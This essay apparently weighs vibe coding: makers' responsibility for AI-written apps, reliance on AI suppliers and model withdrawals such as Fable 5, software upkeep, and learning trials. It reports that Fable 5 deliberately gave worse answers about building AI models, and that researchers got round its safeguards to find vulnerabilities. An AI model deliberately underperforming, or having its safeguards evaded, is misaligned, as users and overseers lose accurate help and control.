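If a volunteer vibe codes a membership app for a swimming club and puts it online, where it leaks the members' addresses, she can be at fault without knowing what a database query is. She is at fault if she knew the app held addresses, knew that strangers might get at them, and could have kept the list on paper. Dash (2025), in *vibe coding empowering and imprisoning*, worries that people who don't understand the generated code won't know when it is insecure, but the volunteer does know that nobody has checked it.

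Some more lenient philosophers would blame John for discarding the booklet only if he realized at the time that this was wrong. By that standard, a maker who never thought about strangers might escape blame. If these philosophers are right, Reitz's lessons about servers and data matter more, because people who have had them can no longer say they didn't know.

Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) gives Reitz firmer support. Coeckelbergh notes that Aristotle lists not knowing one's instrument among the ways people can be ignorant of what they are doing. Coeckelbergh's examples include a judge who relies on an AI's estimate that a prisoner will reoffend but can't say how the AI reached it. He also holds that responsible people must be able to answer the people their actions affect. A swimmer whose address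 has leaked may ask the volunteer what happened, and replying "the AI wrote it" would not answer the question.

But Coeckelbergh doesn't demand a complete account of the causes, which people rarely give each other. The volunteer could answer well if she knew what the app stored and on whose computer, who could open it, and what she had tested. She could learn all this without being able to write a loop, though not just by seeing that the app works.

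### Relying on experts and relying on tools

Nobody could meet a demand to understand their tools completely. Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) quotes Louis Bucciarelli, an MIT engineering professor, on a conference speaker who complained that fewer than 20% of Americans knew how their telephone worked. Bucciarelli could picture the diaphragm and the coil, but when he thought about long-distance call routing, echo suppression, satellites and the phone company's finances, he wondered whether anyone knew how a telephone works.

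Programmers are in the same position. Reitz is best known for Requests, a Python library with the slogan "HTTP for Humans", which lets programmers ignore many details of how computers exchange web pages. Levy's hackers would have disliked it. They generally avoided even FORTRAN, because its compiler put an extra step between them and the machine.

Simon Wardley, who writes about technology strategy, answers this objection in the comments on the same post. He says it has never mattered that no individual understands everything. An executive who doesn't read code relies on a chain of people who do, so someone understands each part, or could with effort. He objects that with AI-generated code, people have handed over the understanding as well as the work, and there may be nobody in the chain who understands the code.

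People rely on such chains for almost everything, including their cars and medicines. Guerrero observes in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a society that divides labor also divides knowledge. Hardwig (1985) asks in *Epistemic Dependence* whether one person can rationally believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it. A patient may have good reasons to think that her doctor has good reasons, because the doctor has trained for years and holds a license, and the patient can complain or sue if the treatment was careless.

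The chain can have gaps, though. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They trusted it because so many people had taken it. People can likewise reasonably trust a tool that nobody fully understands if it has a good enough record. If a coding agent has produced thousands of sound membership apps, the volunteer has some reason to trust the next one.

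But the volunteer's program is new and untried, and nobody else is responsible for it. According to Wolfram's *Business Innovation Managing Life QA May 13 2026 Transcript* (2026), when a company's developers use AI, the person who reviews a change is responsible for making sure it works. The Wall Street Journal's *Vibe-Coded AI ‘Slop’ Is Flooding the World* (2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers can have Codex check AI-written code, but a human engineer still has to answer for it in critical systems with millions of users. The volunteer has no reviewer. Coeckelbergh assumes that an AI can't be responsible for anything, so responsibility falls to the people who develop and use it. AI companies generally give no warranty for the code their tools produce.

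Most free software also comes without a warranty, and hospitals and banks use it every day, so a warranty can't be the whole difference. But users of free software can often reach the people who wrote it, and thousands of others have run the same version and reported its faults. The volunteer's app has no one but her to answer users and find faults. If she publishes it, she takes on the reviewer's job as well as the customer's. She could share that work by asking a programmer to look the app over, or reduce it by not collecting addresses.

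This makes the division of labor a good answer to the claim that everyone who makes software must understand code, but it doesn't excuse publishing software that nobody has checked. This also means that Reitz's argument doesn't cover many personal programs, since his examples all involve other people's data, money or machines. Stallman, who thinks it unjust to give people software they can't change, says that someone who writes a program and uses it privately "does no wrong to others". The translator's tool is a partial exception, because her invoices contain her clients' details.

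### Whether hands-on work makes people careful

Levy's own hackers fit the second premise poorly. When the railroad club needed parts, a few members, who called themselves the Midnight Requisitioning Committee, waited until dark and took them from wherever on campus people kept them. Levy notes that they were scrupulously honest about most other things, and calls this exception "a willful blindness". Samson made little effort to help others understand one program he circulated, however well he understood it himself. It had several hundred instructions and a single comment, RIPJSB, beside the number 1750, which puzzled people until someone remembered that Johann Sebastian Bach died in 1750.

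Rushkoff and Stallman also complain mainly about people who understand their software very well and use it to steer or spy on others, so understanding doesn't guarantee good conduct. Reitz could reply that he only calls understanding necessary, and that programmers who have seen a system fail are more careful with the next one. This is plausible, but people can learn care in other ways. Doctors learn confidentiality from their training, and may guard patients' records better than a hobbyist who has programmed for years. Vibe coders see things break too, as Blashki did with his ten apps. Reitz relies on his own experience and doesn't compare people who can program with people who can't.

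### What prompting leaves out

People who vibe code skip the hands-on work, but other ways of using AI can leave much of it in place. In May 2025 Willison reposted a passage by Ashley Willis, who had learned a lot from chasing bugs in broken tutorials and feared that new developers would miss that experience. A mentor told her that debugging AI-generated code is much like joining a project with years of old code, where a newcomer has to make sense of other people's decisions.

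An AI can also explain its code to anyone who asks. Wardley objects that the systems only produce plausible-sounding explanations for code they have already written, but the user can often test an explanation. Suppose that, according to the agent's explanation, a certain line sets the translator's tax rate at 20%. She can change it to 10% and see whether the tax on an old invoice halves. This follows the hands-on imperative on a small scale, without requiring her to write the line herself. An agent can also run the test and show her the result.

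All this depends on her wanting to look, and someone whose program seems to work has little reason to, so Reitz's advice to read code is sensible. His rule about auditing is much stricter, because noticing that a security check is missing from several thousand lines is far harder than following what one line does. If every maker had to do the audit personally, almost no non-programmer could publish anything. The rule is more reasonable if someone else may do the audit.

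### Newcomers and the hackers' own standards

A rule that people must learn to code before they build also conflicts with the hackers' dislike of credentials. They accepted twelve-year-old Peter Deutsch because he could program, although some graduate students objected. Around the same time, a student named Bob Wagner spent months writing 3,000 lines of code that made the computer behave like a desk calculator, then used it to do his numerical analysis homework. His professor gave him a zero for using a computer. Some programmers' contempt for vibe coding seems similar to the professor's complaint, though Wagner knew exactly what his program did.

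Reitz accepts the point about access, calling AI-assisted coding the closest anyone has come to the early hackers' hope that everyone could use computers. But those hackers also judged people by their code as well as by what it did. When Samson made the TX-0 play Bach, outsiders heard something like a toy piano, while his friends admired the program. By that standard, the swimming club's volunteer doesn't need a degree or a course, but she should have someone who knows about security examine the app before the members use it. Audits of published programs show why it could easily fail.

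### Understanding for its own sake

Some programmers want to understand their software whether or not anyone's safety depends on it. Brennan (2026), in *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, suggests that people automate the tasks they don't value. He uses a dishwasher because he only wants clean dishes, but he crochets by hand because he enjoys it, even though he could buy a scarf cheaply. Brennan fixes bugs in the Linux operating system for a living, and he finds creating and understanding software worthwhile in itself. He thinks people who love coding agents value that process much less than the result, and he calls this "quite a normal view".

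Brennan's rule is too simple for many people who would like to understand their software but have no time, or who think, as Radochia does, that they could never learn. It does describe a difference that better AI won't remove. Hall (2026) gives an example in *On Making*. His wife wanted flash cards for learning Spanish, with words from a spreadsheet. He asked Claude how to get the data out of the spreadsheet, told it not to generate any code, and wrote the 177 lines himself. He estimates that this took about fifty times as long as it would have taken Claude. His wife only wanted the cards, but Hall was proud of the program because he had made it, and he says he can't be proud of anything he has asked Claude to write.

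Hall doesn't claim that she should have felt otherwise, and neither he nor Brennan gives her a reason to learn. Seymour Papert tried to give everyone a reason. Papert, a mathematician at MIT, helped create Logo, a programming language for children, in the 1960s, and set out his ideas in his 1980 book *Mindstorms*. Children used Logo to steer a "turtle", a small robot or a shape on a screen, which drew a line as it moved. To work out how to make it draw a circle, a child could walk in a circle herself and notice that she went forward a little, turned a little and repeated. If the turtle drew something else, she looked for the bug instead of concluding that she was bad at mathematics. Papert believed that children who programmed this way would learn to think about their own thinking.

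A child who asks an AI for a circle doesn't have to work out the steps for drawing it. If working them out has the benefits Papert claimed, even people who dislike programming have a reason to learn some. The evidence is mixed. In 1984 the psychologists Roy Pea and Midian Kurland reported that children who had spent a year with Logo planned a set of classroom chores no better than children who had not. In 2019 Ronny Scherer and colleagues combined 105 studies and found that learning to program improved other thinking skills moderately on average, with the largest gains in skills close to programming. Other school subjects train thinking too, so a moderate benefit doesn't show that programming deserves more time than they do.

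Papert also knew that enthusiasm can't be handed out. In the preface to *Mindstorms*, he described falling in love with gears as a small child and later using them to make sense of mathematics. He warned that giving every child a set of gears would miss the point, because what mattered was his love for them. He hoped that computers would appeal to more children because they can take many forms.

Schools have children sing and read poems, knowing that many will never care for it, partly because children can't find out what they love without trying it. The same reasoning supports letting every child program something by hand. But it doesn't give an adult who wants the news on his watch a reason to take a programming course first. Brennan now tries to be honest with himself about whether he wants a program or wants to learn from making it. He says he has to "do it the hard way" only when he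 wants to learn.

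## What convenience costs: dependence, upkeep and compulsion

An adult who only wants a finished program can reasonably have an AI write it, but problems may come later. The program will need repairs that she can't make herself, and because the first one was so easy to build, she may build more that she doesn't need. Two critics who wrote before coding agents existed help clarify what should count as a drawback.

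### Two older criticisms of convenience

In *The Tyranny of Convenience*, a New York Times essay, Columbia law professor Tim Wu (2018) grants that easier tools free people from drudgery, but objects to letting ease decide everything. He compares climbing a mountain with taking a tram to the top. Both end in the same place, but convenience is "all destination and no journey". He lists carving wood, fixing a broken appliance and writing code among the pursuits that are worth their difficulty. For Wu, then, losing the effort is itself a harm. He also sees a harm to society, because the easier Amazon is to use, the more powerful it becomes, which makes it even easier to use.

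The lost effort matters to people like Hall, who couldn't be proud of a program Claude had written. But Wu asks people to choose some inconvenience and lets them decide which. Someone who grows her own vegetables has already followed his advice, so his essay gives her no particular reason to learn Python. His point about monopoly, however, concerns everyone who uses an AI.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich cared more about control than effort. He called a tool "convivial" if anyone can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. Nobody should need a certificate to use it or be forced to use it. By contrast, he argued that industrial tools let their designers decide what the tools mean to other people. He thought institutions pass two "watersheds". After the first, they bring clear benefits, as medicine did with clean water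 and quinine. After the second, further growth does more harm than good. Illich believed cars had passed the second watershed because society spent more time on traffic than it saved.

Illich did not oppose advanced technology as such. He counted the telephone as convivial because callers can say what they like, even though someone has to run the network centrally. He disliked licenses that reserve a tool, such as the dentist's drill, for one profession. A coding agent meets most of his criteria better than a programming language does, since far more people can use it. But it is further from his ideal of "tools least controlled by others", because a few companies own the leading models and decide who may use them, for what, and at what price.

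### Relying on a supplier for repairs

Someone who can't read code needs an AI for every later change to her program, even to correct one number. Armin Ronacher, an experienced programmer who uses coding agents himself, observed in his January 2026 essay *Agent Psychosis* that people who have never programmed "now wield tremendous powers" and lose them when their subscription reaches its usage limit. He also thought that AI companies were almost certainly selling below cost and that the discounted plans might not last.

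GitHub changed one such plan five months later. Under the old pricing for Copilot, its coding assistant, a quick question could cost the same as a session of several hours. On June 1, 2026, GitHub (2026) began charging by the amount of text the AI reads and writes, and called the old pricing "no longer sustainable". The basic plan still costs $10 a month and now includes $10 of use. Customers who run out can no longer continue with a cheaper model.

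Such changes matter more to people who build all day than to those who need an occasional repair. *Good vibes, bad vendors*, a 2026 essay on AI coding for newsrooms and non-profits, estimates the bill for an engineer who relies on Claude Code every day at hundreds of dollars a week. If the translator's invoice tool breaks twice a year, she could subscribe for only those two months, which would cost $40 at the price Radochia paid.

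A closed account is harder to plan for. In April 2026, Anthropic closed more than 60 Claude accounts at a company called Belo, with a vague notice about its usage policy and a web form for appeals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo regained access after 15 hours and a public outcry, and that the only apparent explanation was a false positive. Other users said they had been submitting the same form for months without success. A private customer with no online following would probably have the same trouble.

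Belo's staff had lost the model, their conversation histories, and the connections they had set up between Claude and other programs. Someone who builds an app at home can have a smaller version of this problem, since the chat where she explained what she wanted may be the only description of it. She can have the AI write out that description and keep it with the code somewhere the supplier doesn't control.

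### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to suspend two AI models, and no customer could have appealed. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners on June 9. On June 12 it received an export-control order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously caused general access to a model to be suspended. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1, after 19 days.

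Suppose a woman who can't program had used Fable 5 on June 10 to build an app that tracks which neighbors have borrowed her tools, and found a bug on June 13. The app would have kept running, because its code was on her own computer and didn't depend on Fable 5. She could have asked an older Claude model to fix the bug, since the order left all other Claude models available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). She could also have taken the files to a rival such as Codex. *Good vibes, bad vendors* points out that source code is plain text, so almost any tool can work with it. Or she could have paid a programmer to fix it.

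If every AI company had shut her out, she could still have tried an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines. Free tools such as Aider and Cline can write code with these models. But this is the hardest option for a beginner, and *Good vibes, bad vendors* warns that most small organizations can't afford the hardware. The hardware problem is easing, at least for smaller models. By November 2026 Willison (2026) was running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. It would do far worse than Fable 5 on a large job, but it might well be enough to fix a bug in a list of borrowed tools.

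A neighbor who knew how to code could also have fixed the bug by hand, provided she had stayed in practice. That is a modest advantage for a small app and a 19-day gap.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A coding agent differs most from Illich's telephone in who controls its use. He thought officials could not define what people say to each other on the phone, but an AI company can decide which repairs its model will attempt and change the rules later.

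Competition limits what a supplier can do with this power. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for each use, but from July 20 it kept the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes this decision mainly to OpenAI's rival model GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers on the cheaper Pro plan still had to pay per use, but received a one-time $100 credit. So far, the convenience of these tools has not produced the monopoly Wu would predict, though it might if one company pulled far ahead.

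Switching suppliers is easy only for people who have the code, and some people build inside a supplier's own system. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Agent Builder, its tool for assembling AI agents, on November 30. Its *Deprecations* page directs users to two other OpenAI products. *Good vibes, bad vendors* raises the possibility that suppliers will one day promote their own programming languages to make leaving harder.

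Most people would otherwise use a commercial app, which leaves them more dependent. They can't inspect or change it, and they may lose it entirely when its maker withdraws it. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) advised users of OpenAI's Atlas web browser to export their bookmarks before August 9, because the company was shutting the browser down. The woman with the borrowed tools, by contrast, could lose her AI supplier and still have her app.

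### Why working programs stop working

Her app may still fail even if nobody touches it. *Addressing Research Software Sustainability via Institutes* (2021) describes scientific software as a stack of layers. A project's own scripts depend on specialist tools, which depend on general libraries (ready-made code that many programs share), which depend on the operating system and the hardware. Other people keep changing the lower layers, and any change may stop the scripts from working. Programmers use the term "breaking change" for a change to a library that makes existing programs fail. As *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) notes, an application can depend on hundreds of libraries, many of them only because other libraries need them, so the problem may start in code the app's maker has never heard of.

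A maker can often avoid a breaking change by keeping the old version of the library, though she then misses later security fixes. She can't keep an old version of an online service, because its owner changes it for everyone. For example, OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API on August 26, 2026, after which every request to it failed. An API lets one program send requests to another, and this one let other people's programs hold conversations with OpenAI's models. In its *Assistants migration guide*, OpenAI recommends rebuilding old assistants as "prompt objects" but warns that it is withdrawing those too.

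Companies also retire AI models. Code that a model has already written is unaffected, but programs that call the model as they run will break. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped answering requests on November 30, 2026, two months after the company announced its retirement. A recipe box that only stores recipes would still work, but one that asked Sonnet 4.5 to suggest a dinner each evening would stop making suggestions until someone switched it to a newer model. This can also affect people who have never seen any code. Make, a service for linking apps without programming, warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations using two older Claude models would fail after that date.

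A warning that a model or API is being retired helps only if someone notices and understands it. Anthropic emails customers whose programs still call a model it is about to retire, but that doesn't help a club if the volunteer who opened the account has left. In *Deprecation Notice*, a post on the help forum of the software company Zoho, a user pastes in OpenAI's email about the Assistants API and asks what it means and what to do. *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?* is by someone who had almost finished an app that depended on that API. Both users were at least warned, but if one of Radochia's data feeds changed its format, his watch might just keep showing an old stock price.

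Coding agents are well suited to this kind of repair because the new version usually comes with instructions. Dash, who used to build websites professionally and now codes only occasionally, compares returning to changed tools to being an electrician who suddenly has to work in French. AI now helps him with the unfamiliar parts. A beginner can paste in an error message, or OpenAI's email, and ask for a fix. She can also reduce upkeep from the start by asking for a program that needs no outside services. The translator's invoice tool, for example, could be one file that reads a spreadsheet on her computer.

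Upkeep is still the best argument for buying software. A company that sells an app can watch for breaking changes and make each repair once for all its customers, who may never notice a problem. This is a strong point in favor of Yglesias's preference for buying software, but he also has to accept whatever else the company changes in the same update.

### Whether AI limits what people can invent

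Dash has spent decades trying to make programming easier for everyone, and he is torn about AI coding tools. But he is sure that vibe coding can't produce "anything truly radical," mainly because language models learn from existing work. Even if the person writing the prompt had a brilliant idea, he argues, the system would be "hemmed in" by its training data.

AI-produced mathematics has since refuted this as a general claim about language models. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. According to Scott Aaronson's post "The Mathocalypse", Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged that the proof uses a completely new construction. Understanding AI reported that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent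 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, that he had found with Claude.

One difference between software and mathematics supports Dash's argument. People had stated both of these mathematical problems long before, and a computer can check a proof line by line, but no computer could have checked in 1990 whether the World Wide Web, Dash's own example, was a good idea. He says that the Web was mostly plain text, in formats that had been around for years, and that the leap was an insight into how people behave. But that makes the Web a poor example for his conclusion, because if the code was the easy part, an AI could write it for someone who had the insight and couldn't program.

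His worry about habit is more convincing. He asks what happens to people's imagination when they choose among an AI's suggestions instead of starting from nothing. Wu made a similar complaint about Facebook, where people express their individuality by picking a background photograph. Someone who asks an AI for "a habit tracker" will probably get one much like her neighbor's. Radochia got something unusual because he knew what he wanted, down to the typeface. But a person who installs a commercial habit tracker gets the same one as every other customer and can't ask for a different one.

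Dash also doubts that AI companies would help anyone build a technology that threatened them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* offers some support for this, reporting that Fable 5 at its release gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. That could hinder a would-be competitor, who might then turn to another company's model, but it wouldn't affect personal projects such as Waxman's baby schedule.

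### Building tools that nobody uses

Some people have the opposite problem and can't stop making things. Ronacher writes that he did not sleep when a friend got him hooked on Claude in 2025. He spent two months prompting it and built "a ton of tools I did not end up using much". He felt great about several of them before he realized that he wasn't using them or that they didn't work as he had expected.

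Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay on the AI education site fast.ai, compares vibe coding to gambling. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called the absorption people feel when a task matches their skill and they can see how well they are doing "flow". Gambling researchers write of "dark flow", which is just as absorbing but lacks those conditions. Some slot machines play a victory tune when a player bets 20 cents and wins back 15, even though the player has lost 5 cents. Thomas thinks vibe coding offers similar false wins. The agent produces a lot of code and seems productive, but users may not learn for weeks that the program has hidden bugs or that they can't change it. Choosing among options the AI has proposed also makes them feel more in control than they are.

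This is an analogy backed by testimony, and Thomas gives no figures on how many people build compulsively. She does cite a July 2025 experiment by the research group METR, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. Developers may well still overestimate how much AI speeds them up, since people are still poor judges of their own speed.

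Unused tools are less wasteful than they sound if each takes little time to build. In the translator's invented figures, a program takes 6 hours to build, and one that she uses for three years saves her 27 hours after repairs. If she drops the failures at once, she saves time overall as long as she uses more than two of every nine programs she builds. If she uses fewer than that, she has passed Illich's second watershed, and her tools take more time than they save. Wu quotes the feminist writer Betty Friedan, who thought in 1963 that the American housewife, despite her new appliances, probably spent more time on housework than her grandmother had.

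The figures don't include lost sleep, but AI is not the only cause of it. Levy's hackers stayed up at night to use the TX-0, and a beginner can lose a weekend to Python just as easily. The supplier's financial incentive is new. With a flat subscription, it makes the least from its heaviest users, but when it charges by use, as GitHub now does, it earns more the longer they go on. Many free commercial apps also earn more the longer people stay, because they sell advertising, whereas someone who builds an app for herself doesn't need to design it to hold her attention.

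Ronacher seems to have calmed down. In December 2025 he wrote that he had found "a new stable status quo" in his thinking about agents (Ronacher, 2025), and a month later he still called them a huge boost to productivity. But he had twenty years of programming experience and could tell when a tool was no good by looking at how it was built. A beginner who can't do that can still use each new tool for two weeks before starting on the next.

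## Experiments on whether people still learn when AI writes the code

If Ronacher leaves all coding to agents, he may gradually lose the ability to recognize a badly built tool. This is skill erosion, the loss of an ability through disuse. A beginner has no such ability to lose, but she could build one app after another without learning to program. That would be a failure of skill formation, which means acquiring a new ability.

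People often use the word "erosion" both for losing a skill and for being slower to build one. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) uses it to mean that people's skill grows more slowly than it would have with ordinary practice, not the decay of skill they already have. Yao also cites a study of doctors that comes much closer to showing the loss of existing skill. After an AI began helping them find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, their detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. For Radochia, and for most people who vibe code because they have no alternative, the experiments that matter are about building skill.

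### Good output and learning

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates what people produce with an AI from the change in what they can do without it. Fan writes Y for the immediate output, such as an essay or a working app. K₀ is what a person can do unaided at the start, and K₁ is what the same person can do unaided after using AI for a while. Learning is the difference:

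**ΔK = K₁ − K₀**

To measure properly what someone has learned, researchers have to take the AI away, let some time pass, and set problems the person has not seen before. A good app built with AI is evidence only of what the person can produce with AI. Blashki's ten apps, for example, show how much a doctor can make with an agent, but not whether Blashki could now write a small program alone.

Psychologists drew this distinction long before chatbots existed, because how well people do during practice is a poor guide to what they will remember. Practice that feels harder often teaches more, which Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call "desirable difficulties". The flash cards that Hall made for his wife rely on this effect. Reading a list of Spanish words beside their translations would be easier for her than trying to recall each one before turning the card over, but recalling a word makes it easier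 to recall next time. According to Fan, the effort of noticing and correcting one's own mistakes also helps people learn. A programmer whose code fails has to guess what is wrong, test the guess and try again. Someone who receives working code from an AI can finish the program without doing any of this.

Difficulty doesn't always help, though. Fan describes a trial with 329 students in which some received direct advice on their work and others received only questions meant to make them reflect. Those given direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work, apparently because beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

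### Engineers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week. Each had to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run, and code that fetches records and handles any that are missing. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A random half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. Afterward, all 52 took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

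The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had not averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer with AI did worse than about 77% of those without it. The groups differed most on questions about finding errors.

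Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and some spent as much as 11 minutes writing requests. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

The finding about time would not apply to someone who can't program. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users were clearly faster because the others got stuck on ordinary details of Python, such as how to format text. Shen and Tamkin wanted to measure how well people learned Trio, so in the main trial they gave everyone hints about those details. A beginner would get stuck on such details in nearly every line. Today's coding agents also need much less help from the user than a chat assistant did.

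Screen recordings suggest why the programmers without AI learned more. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into only one. Many of the additional errors involved Trio itself. For example, the word "await" makes the program run certain functions and wait for their results, and Python gives a warning when a programmer leaves it out. To get rid of the warning, people had to understand how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz tested.

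Shen and Tamkin also watched what the AI users did with the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups:

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and solved errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
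| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations throughout averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged 33%. People who typed out the AI's code learned no more than people who pasted it. The two who scored 86% had the AI write the code first and then asked about it. Whether people work out what the code does may therefore matter more than who writes it.

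But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked how something works may be the ones who would have learned it anyway. The average gap between the AI users and the others doesn't have this weakness, because the trial assigned the assistant at random. The trial came out of a research program at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so a commercial motive is unlikely to explain such an unflattering result.

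### Students and the code they handed in

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, studied people closer to beginners. Nearly all of their 55 computer science students in Sydney had a year or less of experience with the programming language C. The students had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The ChatGPT users' programs scored 89% on automatic tests, compared with 69% for the Google users' programs. The ChatGPT users took 16 minutes on average, and the Google users took 24.

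The students then answered ten questions from memory, some about C in general and some about the details of their own programs. This time the ChatGPT users did worse, with 41% against 53%. Two days later they took the same quiz again and scored 39% against 52%. One of the questions asked for a line of the code they had handed in:

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled a line accurately on the day | 48% | 85% |
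| Recalled a line accurately after 48 hours | 45% | 65% |
| Could recall no line on the day | 24% | 4% |
| Could recall no line after 48 hours | 41% | 4% |

These percentages come from a single question and fewer than 30 students per group, and Bergh and Vassar ran no statistical test on them. They are also unsurprising, since a student who pastes a line doesn't have to compose it. The ChatGPT users seemed aware of this, and on average called only 45% of their submitted answers their own, compared with 81% among the other students. The students also had to remember a line but did not have to write a new one, which is a different skill. The full quiz is better evidence because it also covered general ideas, but it still tested memory.

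On the full quiz, both groups forgot at about the same rate over the two days, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with. The students without AI reported a steeper rise in mental effort as the tasks got harder, which fits the idea of desirable difficulties. But they also worked almost 50% longer, and the extra time may explain some of the gap between the groups.

### Trials in which AI helped or did no harm

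Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use ChatGPT and similar tools, and about 70% of those allowed to do so did. On a test without AI straight afterward, the students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the rest. On another unaided test a week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead. One likely reason for the opposite result is time, since most students used the full 35 minutes whether or not they had AI.

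The gain after a week falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students admitted breaking the rules in the first session, and excluding them reduces the immediate gain to 0.15.

The subject matter probably made a difference too. The Middlebury students needed to understand facts and ideas, which ChatGPT could explain without doing the learning for them. Of the students who used it, 61% used it only for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work. Those 9%, about six people, got very high marks for the essays they wrote with it, but a week later, without AI, they wrote no better than students who had never had it. In a programming exercise, AI can do the part of the work that would have taught the student something.

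Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that AI will make students learn more in general. Outside a laboratory, students can use the saved time for something else, as the students in Sydney could when they finished early.

Other trials involved programming and found no loss. Contractor and Reyes summarize one from 2023 in which Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Some of the children could use Codex, which was then an early OpenAI model that wrote code from descriptions, not the agent Radochia used. The children with Codex did far better during the training. On a test without AI, they scored about the same as the others (61.3% against 62.9%). A week later they were somewhat better at changing existing programs, though this difference may be due to chance. They had also changed code by hand during the course, so they could not leave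 all the thinking to the model. The model was weak by current standards, and the trial is mainly of historical interest.

More recent programming trials give mixed results. Lehmann and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 176 German university students, some of whom had ChatGPT while they practiced Python. In a later test without AI, the ChatGPT users scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher than the others, but neither result was statistically significant on its own. Bassner and colleagues (2026) studied 275 students at the Technical University of Munich who did a 90-minute Java exercise. AI improved their marks on the exercise but made no measurable difference to what they learned. In *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (Andleeb, Kantorski and Carver, 2025), 27 first-year students used ChatGPT for one of two C assignments. They finished in less than half the usual time, with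 mixed results on questions about concepts, but the study is very small and some of its tables contradict its text.

Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in unaided performance across 14 trials with students, in subjects from medicine to languages. The average leaves out Shen and Tamkin's trial because its participants were working programmers, but it is still good evidence that people can study with AI and still learn. Results from the programming trials range from a large loss to a modest gain, and the trials differ too much in length, tools and tests to show whether AI affects learning differently in programming than in other subjects.

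### Hints and full answers

Results vary partly with what the AI gives the learner. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported a trial with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey practicing mathematics. Some had ordinary GPT-4, which would solve any problem for them, some had a version that gave hints but not the answer, and the rest had no AI. Fan reports that the students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. The students who got hints did 127% better in practice, with no detectable loss on the exam.

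The 17% loss in Turkey was much smaller than the gap of 17 percentage points on the Trio quiz. The Turkish figure is a percentage of the other students' average mark, and Contractor and Reyes convert it to 0.19 standard deviations, about a quarter of the gap between the programmers. The comparison of hints with answers is strong evidence because the students did not choose which AI they got. But the hints only prevented the harm, since students who got them did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI and ended up knowing no more.

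Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered randomly chosen students toward learning with the AI. In four of them, this raised students' scores on work done without AI. The Munich programming trial was one of the two where it did not. Students there who had a tutor designed to guide them through the exercise learned about as much as those who had ordinary ChatGPT, so hints have not yet been shown to teach programming better than answers do.

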